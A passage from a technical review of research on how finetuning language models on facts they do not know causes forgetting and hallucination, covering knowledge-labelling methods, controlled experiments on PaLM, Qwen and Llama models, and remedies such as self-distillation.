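| HighlyKnown | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 14.1% |
| Unknown | 1.8% |

SliCK's categories are in the right order, which strongly supports using it to forecast what the model will answer. The table also shows that the line between Known and Unknown is somewhat arbitrary. SliCK counts WeaklyKnown facts as Known, but the finetuned model failed to answer about 86% of them correctly, so for forecasting they are much closer to Unknown than to MaybeKnown.

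The finetuned models answered so few of the Unknown facts correctly that Gekhman and colleagues concluded at most about 3% of the Unknown labels were wrong. That is convincing if knowing a fact means being able to produce it. But if a model had stored a fact and still couldn't produce it after finetuning, this check would treat the Unknown label as correct. Accuracy after finetuning therefore can't settle whether a probe has found real knowledge that sampling missed.

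### Checking the labels by rewording the question

A method that measures knowledge should give the same result when only the wording of a statement changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* for P(True), a linear probe and a small neural-network probe. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each altered version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

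With Llama 3.1 8B and a set of simple statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three got worse as the statements became less familiar. P(True) declined fastest, with a standardised slope against perplexity of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline comes from the hidden states and not just from a probe that had learned one wording. The drop could be larger for someone who trains a probe once and applies it to differently worded finetuning data.

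On MMLU, the methods separated true from false better for questions that the model answered correctly, but when the wording changed, this separation worsened about as quickly as it did for the other questions.

A method can be stable and still useless, as when it labels every fact Unknown. The model can also repeat the same mistake under every wording. Kissling and colleagues tested how well agreement between wordings predicts a correct answer, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For Qwen3.5 9B, the share of five wordings that gave the same answer scored 0.153, no real improvement on the 0.155 for the model's confidence under a single wording. Averaging the model's confidence across the wordings reduced the score to 0.095. Agreement between wordings is therefore more useful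 when combined with the probabilities than as a simple count.

A method's overall score can also stay the same while many of its individual decisions change. Zhao and colleagues measured how well self-reflection found Mistral's wrong answers on MMLU with an F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of wrong answers the method caught. The score averaged 0.50 both before and after small changes to the prompt, but shuffling the answer options changed 37% of the individual decisions. Anyone choosing targets one fact at a time would need to count these changes separately.

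### Checking the labels on facts with a known history

The most direct check uses facts that a model definitely has or hasn't seen. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people, 64,000 by default, so the researchers knew exactly which people were in each model's training data. They compared each model's predictions about people it had never seen with a no-knowledge baseline, the best a model could do without information about the individual. If the predictions are worse than the baseline, the model is overconfident about people it hasn't seen.

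The same design could test a method for estimating knowledge. A tester would apply the method to facts from the training biographies and to facts about people absent from the training data, then count how often it labelled the unseen facts Known. Known facts mislabelled Unknown would be harder to count, because the model may not have learned every fact it was trained on. If every unseen fact concerned an unfamiliar name, a method that only detected unfamiliar names would pass. Leaving one detail, such as the person's birthplace, out of many of the training biographies would prevent this.

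*LUMOS* tests the idea on a more ordinary model, OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Its four-option questions concern entities that appear often in the data, entities that appear exactly once, and events from after the model's release. The 7B model answered 87% of questions about frequent entities correctly but only 54% of those about entities seen once. The probe scored almost the same on both groups, at 82 and 84. *LUMOS* concludes that the model encodes rare facts it can't reliably express.

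*LUMOS* warns that the two scales aren't comparable, so the gap between 84 and 54 doesn't measure hidden knowledge. The stronger evidence is that accuracy was 33 points lower on rare entities than on frequent ones, while the probe's score was no lower. On events the model couldn't have read about, the probe scored only 61 to 64, which suggests that it responds to what the model has seen. But those questions came from different sources, and the researchers kept only the ones that three sizes of OLMo 2 had failed in every open-ended attempt. Some of the difference may come from the choice of questions.

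The questions about later events also show how much a multiple-choice test can overstate knowledge. The 32B model had failed all of them without answer options, but with options it got about 44% right, where blind guessing would give 25%. A tester who took correct choices as proof of knowledge would have credited it with many facts it had no chance to learn.

*LUMOS* also asked the models to judge their own answers. The 32B model's judgments were right about 84% of the time on academic material from its training data and 55% of the time on one set of later events. However, its answers were correct 83% and 44% of the time, so calling every answer correct would have scored the same. Most of its apparent self-knowledge on familiar material could therefore come from approving nearly every answer. *LUMOS* notes that it didn't account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

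Probes need a further check because a statement's wording may reveal whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this with a classifier that is given only short sequences of words from the statement and nothing from the model. In one test, probes trained on comparisons between numbers judged Spanish–English translations. Published probes of two models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.97, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49, so wording can't explain the probes' success.

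In another test, the classifier and probes were trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller. The wording-only classifier got every test statement wrong, presumably because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. The probe of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it may have relied on much the same cues. The probe of the larger model scored 0.55.

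### Does finetuning treat hidden knowledge as knowledge?

The most important disagreement for choosing targets is over facts that a probe detects but sampling misses. SliCK would label such a fact Unknown, which suggests leaving it out or training the model to abstain. But if the model has stored the fact, training on the gold answer might just teach it to say what it already knows.

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. *Inside-Out* identifies suitable facts but does not finetune a model on them. The indirect evidence is mixed. Gottesman and Geva's results suggest that a finetuned model can still encode information about a fact it no longer recalls, so finetuning could plausibly restore access. But the finetuned PaLM model in the 2024 study still failed most WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model had occasionally produced. Finetuning on other facts seems to do little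 to help a model recall such facts, although training on the facts themselves might work better.

A direct test would start with facts for which every sampled answer was wrong. Researchers would split these into hidden facts, for which a probe ranked the gold answer first, and facts for which it ranked the gold answer low, matching the two groups on relations and on how famous the subjects are. They would then finetune one copy of the model on each group and a third copy on HighlyKnown facts. If hidden facts count as knowledge for this purpose, the model should learn them about as quickly as the HighlyKnown facts, and training on them should cause about as much forgetting and fabrication. If they behave like the low-ranked group, the probe's ranking gives no reason to treat them differently. The candidate answers would need to include equally unfamiliar wrong names, so that the gold answer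 couldn't rank first by elimination.

Such a test may be missing because it would require so much sampling. In *Inside-Out*, only about 9% of questions had a gold answer that the probe ranked first and the model never generated. The 2024 study finetuned on 6,142 examples at a time. Collecting that many hidden facts at the same rate would take about 68,000 questions and, with 1,000 samples each, 68 million answers. A smaller training set or fewer samples per question would reduce that total, but with fewer samples, more of the "hidden" facts would be ones the model can occasionally produce.

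## What does training on unknown facts do to facts the model already knew?

Several teams have finetuned models on facts that were labeled Unknown by sampling, whether or not the models had hidden knowledge of them, and then tested the models on other facts. The fullest of these experiments is Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 study of PaLM 2-S, in which lower test accuracy is a sign of factual forgetting.

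### Adding unknown facts without adding data

Adding unknown facts to a finetuning set normally makes it larger, so any change in the model could come from the extra training. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues always used 6,142 questions with their gold answers, varying the share of Unknown facts from none to all while keeping the mix of 12 relations the same. They updated all of the model's weights and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded results at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set (early stopping), which came after only 5 to 10 epochs.

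Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, however long the training lasted. Longer training also reduced accuracy more when the share was higher. With half of the facts Unknown, the model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

This decline alone doesn't show that unknown facts are harmful. In a set of fixed size, each unknown fact replaces a known one, so the model might do worse only because it has fewer useful examples. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left.

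At early stopping, removing the Unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown facts were clearly less accurate than models trained without them, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown facts in the data. Without Unknown facts, accuracy hardly changed between early stopping and 50 epochs.

Deleting examples also reduces the number of weight updates in 50 epochs, but this is unlikely to explain why it reduces the damage. Another run in the same study trained on 6,142 HighlyKnown facts, which took as many updates as the full-size sets, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell only from 98.7% at early stopping to 98.4% at the end.

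### Why the harm comes late

The model learns Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. At early stopping, it answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. This may be because training on a Known fact mainly teaches the model to give an answer it already has in the form the task requires, while learning an Unknown fact requires a new association between a subject and an answer, which takes many more passes to form. Forming these associations seems to damage what the model already knew, and early stopping ends training before most of them form.

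Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear regression to the results after each epoch, across all of the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / training examples).

Here a fact counts as learned if the model answers its training question correctly. Take a set that is half Known and half Unknown, and suppose that the model has so far learned 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half. These make up 0.45 and 0.05 of all examples, so the predicted test accuracy is

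36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 ≈ 39.8%.

Once the model has learned everything, both shares are 0.5 and the prediction is 36.4%. Learning the last tenth of the Known half adds about 0.4 points, while learning the rest of the Unknown half subtracts about 3.7.

The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy, but some of its predictions are off by two or three points. For the half-and-half set, it predicts a decline of 3.4 points, close to the measured 4.2, but both of the accuracies it predicts are too low. For a set made up entirely of Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% after 50 epochs, which is higher than the 25.8% the model scored. The damage therefore seems to grow faster than linearly as the share of known facts in the training data falls.

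The harm also reached relations that were missing from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside seven of these, after excluding candidates that closely resembled the training relations (place of death, for instance, is close to place of birth). For the seven, the regression gives

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × (known facts learned / training examples) − 3.0 × (unknown facts learned / training examples).

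The coefficients are less than half as large as before. The biggest drop was about 6 points, compared with about 14 for the relations in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model somewhat worse at naming the founders of companies it knows about.

### Which known facts make the best examples

Unknown facts may be harmful, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the safest training set is one made entirely of facts the model knows perfectly. They trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations. Each cell below gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

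| Training facts | All test facts | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

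The model did best after training on MaybeKnown facts. It scored 3.1 points higher overall than after training on HighlyKnown facts, and about 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown test facts. Practice on facts that the model recalls only under some prompts apparently helps it recall similar facts reliably, and HighlyKnown facts give it less of this practice.

A trainer can get this benefit without discarding every fact that isn't MaybeKnown. The natural mix, in which roughly a third of the facts were Unknown, did as well as MaybeKnown facts alone with early stopping, and did worse only with longer training.

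Training on Unknown facts did far more damage to what the model already knew than overall accuracy shows. Between early stopping and 50 epochs, overall accuracy fell by 11.7 points, but accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, which the model used to get right every time, fell by almost 40 points. The overall drop was smaller because HighlyKnown facts make up less than a quarter of the test set, and small gains on WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts offset some of the loss.

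Training on WeaklyKnown facts had an effect more like training on Unknown facts than on the other Known categories, lowering accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts by 21.5 points. SliCK's boundary between Known and Unknown is therefore a poor guide to which facts are safe for long training. It is more useful to check whether the base model ever answers correctly with greedy decoding.

Training on MaybeKnown facts isn't always this harmless. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B only on MaybeKnown facts, then reclassified all the facts. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Among facts outside the training data, 31% of the WeaklyKnown ones in Qwen and 43% in Llama rose to MaybeKnown or higher, as did 3% and 8% of the Unknown ones.

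But 21% of Qwen's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of Llama's dropped out of that category. Some of this is chance, because a fact loses the HighlyKnown label after one wrong greedy answer in ten, and some facts change category when someone retests the same model. Chance can't easily explain the 9% of Qwen's HighlyKnown facts and 1% of Llama's that went from ten correct greedy answers to none. So Qwen forgot some of its most reliable facts without training on any Unknown ones. Li and colleagues then ran a second round of training that mixed in HighlyKnown facts to limit the forgetting.

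### The same pattern in open-weight models

The 2024 study tested only PaLM 2-S, partly because sorting the facts took so much computation. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in 2026 with Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data.

The smallest model learned the question format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell about 15 points, to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned nearly all of them. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The two larger models lost 11 to 12 points with the Unknown facts and also stayed stable without them.

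Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell by about 21 points in the smallest model and 18 to 19 in the other two. Kaplan and colleagues tested forgetting mainly on HighlyKnown facts. Much of what a typical model knows is less secure, so their results understate how much it would lose.

Training the smallest model on HighlyKnown facts alone also cut its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to below 5%, whereas training on the mixture with Unknown facts left it near 14%. PaLM 2-S likewise scored lower on WeaklyKnown facts after HighlyKnown training than after training on the natural mix. Restricting the data to HighlyKnown facts seems to protect what the model recalls reliably while making the facts it knows only weakly even harder to recall.

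### Invented people

*How do language models learn facts?* uses invented biographies, so it is certain which facts are new to the model. The researchers trained a small model (44 million parameters) on biographies of one group of people, finetuned it on biographies of new people, and tracked its predictions about the original group.

The model's performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. With longer training, the model learned about the new people, and it always kept some of what it had known about the original ones.

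Mixing old biographies back into the finetuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover some of what it had lost and finish with a smaller deficit, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

This timing is hard to reconcile with the results for PaLM 2-S, where early stopping avoided most of the harm. With the batch size Gekhman and colleagues used, 5 to 10 epochs are about 240 to 480 updates. After that much training on only Unknown facts, PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly. The model trained on invented biographies was much smaller and used a learning rate three times as high, and either difference could have made it more prone to forgetting. Still, its collapse suggests that the first few epochs are not always safe.

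Finetuning on rare people from the original training data did not cause such a collapse. In a version with 128,000 people, the model had seen 120,000 of them relatively rarely and got about half of their details right. Further training on these people raised that to nearly 70%. A model can therefore gain a lot from further training on facts it has only partly learned.

### When every fact of one kind is new

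Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked at how unknown facts are distributed across a dataset. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the models the facts for 2,000 of these people through extra pretraining, then used half of the 2,000 as known facts for finetuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the models.

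They then finetuned on all four kinds of fact but took one kind, such as birth years, entirely from the unknown people. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy on known people compared with a model finetuned only on known facts, averaged over the four kinds. A fall from 60% to 30% counts as a 50% drop.

| Model | Epochs | Same kind of fact | Other three kinds | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
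| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 49% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 74% | 3% | 10% |

When the birth years in the training data were all new to the model, it became much worse at giving birth years it had known, but it could still name people's universities. The harm was at least as large in the 8B and 32B models, so size alone doesn't prevent it, although the researchers used a lower learning rate for these two.

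A single epoch caused most of the damage. This may be partly because the known facts were recent and weakly learned, since even the model finetuned only on known facts answered just 44 to 65% of the test questions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same design with real facts from EntityQuestions still produced a fall of 37% for the affected relation.

The number of epochs may also be a poor measure of how far training has gone. Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a continued-pretraining setup, where unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 1 meant many more updates on the same data, and accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. Other ways of increasing the number of updates had a similar effect.

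Keeping some known facts of the affected kind greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. When Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of one kind of fact with unknown facts and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. This fits the results for PaLM 2-S, where the damage accelerated as known facts became scarce. When Dang and colleagues also deleted the remaining known facts of that kind, accuracy fell steeply even if the unknown facts were few.

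Part of that fall may have come from having so few examples of the affected question. Replacing 5% of 1,000 facts and deleting the rest leaves only 50, and a model trained on 50 known facts might also have done poorly. Still, the result suggests that a dataset's overall share of unknown facts can be misleading. A dataset with 5% unknown facts could be risky if those facts include every example of one relation.

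In these experiments, the model may still have known the facts it got wrong. Dang and colleagues also trained models on puzzles, one of which asked for every second letter in the first word of a person's major. When only this puzzle used unknown people, accuracy on it for known people fell from 70.7% to 14.1%. But the model named the academic field of known people's majors 79.0% of the time, slightly more often than before. It could evidently still retrieve the majors for that question, so the training had damaged its ability to use them in the puzzle.

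### Facts the model has seen but barely knows

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that a fact isn't necessarily safe to finetune on just because it appeared in the pretraining data. They trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which appeared much more often than others. Finetuning on the most frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than finetuning on the rarest, even though the model had seen every fact in pretraining. The difference shrank with more pretraining, as the model learned the rare facts better.

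They then tested real models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using the popularity of a question's subject as a rough measure of how well the model knew the fact. Their most careful comparison used only three answers: the United States, soccer and actor. One training set contained well-known subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had different answers.

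Training on well-known subjects gave 44.5% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for obscure ones. Both training sets had the same answers, so differences in the answers can't explain the gap. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) had shown that finetuned models give rare answers too often if those answers appeared in training, and common answers too seldom if they did not appear often enough. Obscure subjects may have rarer answers in ordinary datasets, so an effect of the answers could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of unfamiliar facts.

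Finetuning on obscure subjects was still better than no finetuning, since the base model scored only 20.1% when asked without examples. In this experiment, little-known facts were less useful than well-known ones but did not lower accuracy overall. This is compatible with the experiment on invented biographies, where training on rare people helped. That experiment compared the model with an earlier version of itself, while Ghosal and colleagues compared two finetuned models.

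Their test on history questions gives better evidence of harm. Llama scored 61.4% after training on only the questions it knew best, and adding the rest of the questions, which were less familiar, lowered its score to 58.8%. This drop occurred even though the researchers tuned early stopping separately for each dataset and used whichever of LoRA and full finetuning worked better. It is another reason not to treat the neutral result at early stopping as a general rule.

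On two other question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, and much better than training on the least popular half, so a modest number of familiar facts gave most of the benefit. The choice of training data mattered most for test questions about less popular subjects. In the three-answer experiment, accuracy on the best-known fifth of the test facts was similar whichever set the model trained on.

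### LoRA and ordinary instruction data

Most of these experiments updated all of a model's weights, but many developers use LoRA because it needs less memory. LoRA reduces forgetting only slightly if the model still learns the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 81 to 83% with LoRA and 78% with full finetuning, compared with a peak of 93%. In both cases, the model had learned about 95% of the Unknown facts.

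In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts and retested it on about 21,000 questions. In almost every setting, more facts moved to a lower knowledge category than to a higher one. With ten unknown facts, the reported rates were 0.245 for downward moves and 0.021 for upward ones. When ten HighlyKnown facts were added for each unknown one, the downward rate fell to 0.158 and the upward rate rose to 0.068.

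Training on 50 facts gave a lower rate of downward moves (0.148) than training on ten, so the harm did not simply grow with the number of facts. Pletenev and colleagues used a high learning rate on a model that its developers had already finetuned, so some of the damage may have come from the training procedure rather than the unknown facts. A run on known facts alone would show how much damage the procedure causes by itself.

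Ordinary instruction data is a more realistic test, since most of it isn't isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues finetuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and measured forgetting with 229 questions about facts the model had known well. Accuracy began at 82.1%, rose to 86.9% after three epochs and ended at 79.5% after five.

The final score is 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the starting point. A loss of six questions could be chance. The 7.4-point drop is probably a little overstated, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Both losses are small compared with the 15-point loss in the controlled experiment, and it is unclear how much of either came from unknown facts, since no model was trained on Alpaca without them.

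Early stopping worked less well for Kaplan and colleagues than it had in the 2024 study. They chose the fourth epoch because the model responded best to instructions at that point, but by then its accuracy on known facts had fallen from 86.9% to 80.3%. A trainer who watches only response quality could therefore stop too late to prevent forgetting.

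## Why does learning new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

Learning that an unfamiliar town is in Greece doesn't contradict anything a model knows about Milan, so it isn't obvious why training on many such facts would make the model forget which country Milan is in. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations.

According to the habit explanation, which extends Schulman's argument to old facts, the model learns to answer without relying on its knowledge, even on questions it used to get right. If this is the cause, forgetting should depend on how many unknown facts the training data contains, not on what the names in them look like.

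According to the capacity explanation, a model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. If this is right, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

According to the interference explanation, a model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so changing the weights to store a fact about one subject also changes the model's answers about similar ones. If so, the facts the model forgets should mostly be about subjects that resemble the new ones.

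Earlier evidence of interference came from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace a single fact. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and found the same rings in its hidden states. Replacing one fact also distorted the hidden states of other entities, and the distortion was worse when the edit moved an entity further from its original place. These results may not apply to finetuning, because an edit contradicts something the model has learned, while an unknown fact usually only adds to it.

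### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented places, each paired with a real country chosen at random. The question was always "Which country is X located in?", and only the style of the place name varied.

To make city-like names, they split real place names into tokens and recombined the pieces. For example, "Berg" from Bergamo and "adena" from Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that matched a real place. The other set of places had random identifiers for names, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

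The training sets contained between 1,000 and 1 million new facts. In every run, the model learned all of them and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. Forgetting here means the drop in accuracy on held-out known places from its peak during training. It grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names were city-like, reaching 39 points at 1 million, but stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size when the names were identifiers.

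If the harm came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, it should have been equal in both cases, because both had the same number of unknown facts, the same question and the same kind of target. The result also doesn't fit the capacity explanation, since the model has to store the identifiers too.

A rough calculation shows how little room the new facts need. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. A later estimate, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites, is 3.6 bits. For one fact about each of N subjects, their formula for the number of bits required is roughly

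N log₂(N₀ / N) + N log₂ D,

where N₀ is the number of possible names and D the number of possible answers. An identifier with eight hexadecimal characters has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million of them take about 12 bits each, and choosing one of about 200 countries takes another 7.6. The total is about 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, Qwen 2.5 1.5B can hold about 3 billion, so the new facts would fill less than 1% of it. Finetuning may store facts much less efficiently than this, but it would have to be far less efficient, and only for city-like names, to explain a loss of 39 points.

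Changing the answers made little difference to how much the model forgot. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or identifiers, training on a million city-like places still caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, while training on a million identifiers caused about 4.

They also tested intermediate names, which they made by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with tokens from identifiers. Before any finetuning, they compared the hidden states for each kind of name with those for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

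| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled real cities, the more the model forgot. The researchers measured this resemblance before finetuning, so finetuning can't have created it.

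The experiment covers only one relation and one small model. Its results rule out an indiscriminate habit of guessing, but the model might still learn to guess only when a name looks like that of an unfamiliar town. This selective habit would be hard to tell apart from interference, because it would also affect real towns more when their names resembled the unfamiliar ones, and would hardly appear after training on strings that begin with "Loc_".

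### Facts that share one memory

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues use an associative memory, a simple mathematical model that adds all its facts together in one matrix. Each subject x has a key kₓ, a vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. If a(x) is the stored answer for x, the memory is

W = Σ u_a(x) kₓᵀ, summed over all stored subjects,

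and the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W kₓ. The answer with the highest score wins. If all the keys were at right angles, looking up Milan would return only the answer stored for Milan. In practice keys overlap, so other subjects contribute to Milan's scores.

One training step on a new subject n with answer a adds η(u_a − ū)kₙᵀ to the matrix. Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the answers. For an old subject o, the score of answer y then changes by

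η u_y · (u_a − ū) × (kₙ · kₒ).

The part before the multiplication sign is the change towards the new answer. The last part is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that change carries over to the old fact.

Suppose that there are only two possible answers, Italy and Greece, whose output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. For Milan, Italy scores 2.00 and Greece 0.50. A training example then places Bergadena in Greece, to which the model had given a probability of 20%. With η = 1, one step raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, Milan's scores move by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The table also shows the effect of a second Greek town with the same numbers, and of two identifiers whose overlap with Milan is only 0.1:

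| Milan's scores | Italy | Greece | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.00 | 0.50 | Italy |
| After Bergadena | 1.44 | 1.06 | Italy |
| After a second city-like name | 0.88 | 1.62 | Greece |
| After two identifiers instead | 1.84 | 0.66 | Italy |

Two city-like names are enough to move Milan to Greece, while identifiers with an overlap of 0.1 would need ten steps.

In the experiment, the new places were spread over many countries, so their pushes partly cancelled. What remains behaves like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The chance of forgetting a fact rises as

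m / (η √(S / d))

falls, where m is the correct answer's lead before finetuning and d is the number of dimensions. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting when there are more new facts, when they overlap more with the old ones, or when the learning rate is higher. It also fits the finding that models forget MaybeKnown facts more readily than HighlyKnown ones, if MaybeKnown answers have smaller leads.

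But one of its predictions appears to be wrong. For 10,000 city-like names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. For a million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting than the names, but they caused at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

The measured similarities may not be the right measure of overlap. Hidden states often share a common component, which makes any two of them more similar. If the new facts are spread evenly over the countries, pushes along that component would largely cancel, and the relevant overlap for identifiers could be much smaller than 0.45. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and list several simplifications, such as assuming that keys don't change during finetuning. The account gives a plausible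 reason why resemblance matters, but we can't yet use it to predict how much a particular dataset will make a model forget.

### What the remedies reveal about the cause

If storing new facts necessarily displaced old ones, no training method could add the first without losing the second. Self-distillation comes close to doing so. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with

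loss = loss on the targets + λ × divergence from the teacher.

The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same training examples. With λ = 1, the model lost about 2 points on held-out known facts, compared with about 15 in ordinary finetuning, and still learned nearly all of the new facts.

The table compares this with other ways of restricting the training. In all cases, the model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B and half of the training facts were Unknown.

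| What the training changes or penalises | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning of all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Large weights (weight decay) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Changes to weights important for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Divergence from the teacher's outputs | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
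| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

Penalizing changes to the weights helped only a little. A stronger penalty on changes to important weights raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. One explanation, from the associative-memory account, is that a weight penalty limits the size of a change regardless of which old facts it affects, while self-distillation limits changes in the answer scores, where the interference occurs.

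In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, self-distillation cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3 even when it matched the teacher's probabilities for only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. Matching 76 random tokens had no effect on forgetting. It is therefore important to preserve how the model divides probability among plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

The hidden states for held-out places also moved less with self-distillation, or with ordinary finetuning on identifiers, than with ordinary finetuning on city-like names. In the first epoch they shifted by about 5% in every case, measured as one minus cosine similarity. The shift then grew to about 11% with ordinary finetuning on city-like names, but stayed near 5% in the other cases.

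These results are strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because the model had room for nearly all of the old and new facts at once. They are weaker evidence on whether the cause is interference or habit. When the teacher doesn't know a fact, it probably divides its probability among several answers, and the penalty discourages the model from putting too much probability on any one of them. That could reduce both interference between facts and a habit of confident guessing.

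Kaplan and colleagues trained some layers of a model and froze the rest. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and, many researchers believe, store much of a model's factual knowledge. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept its old knowledge, but it learned almost none of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

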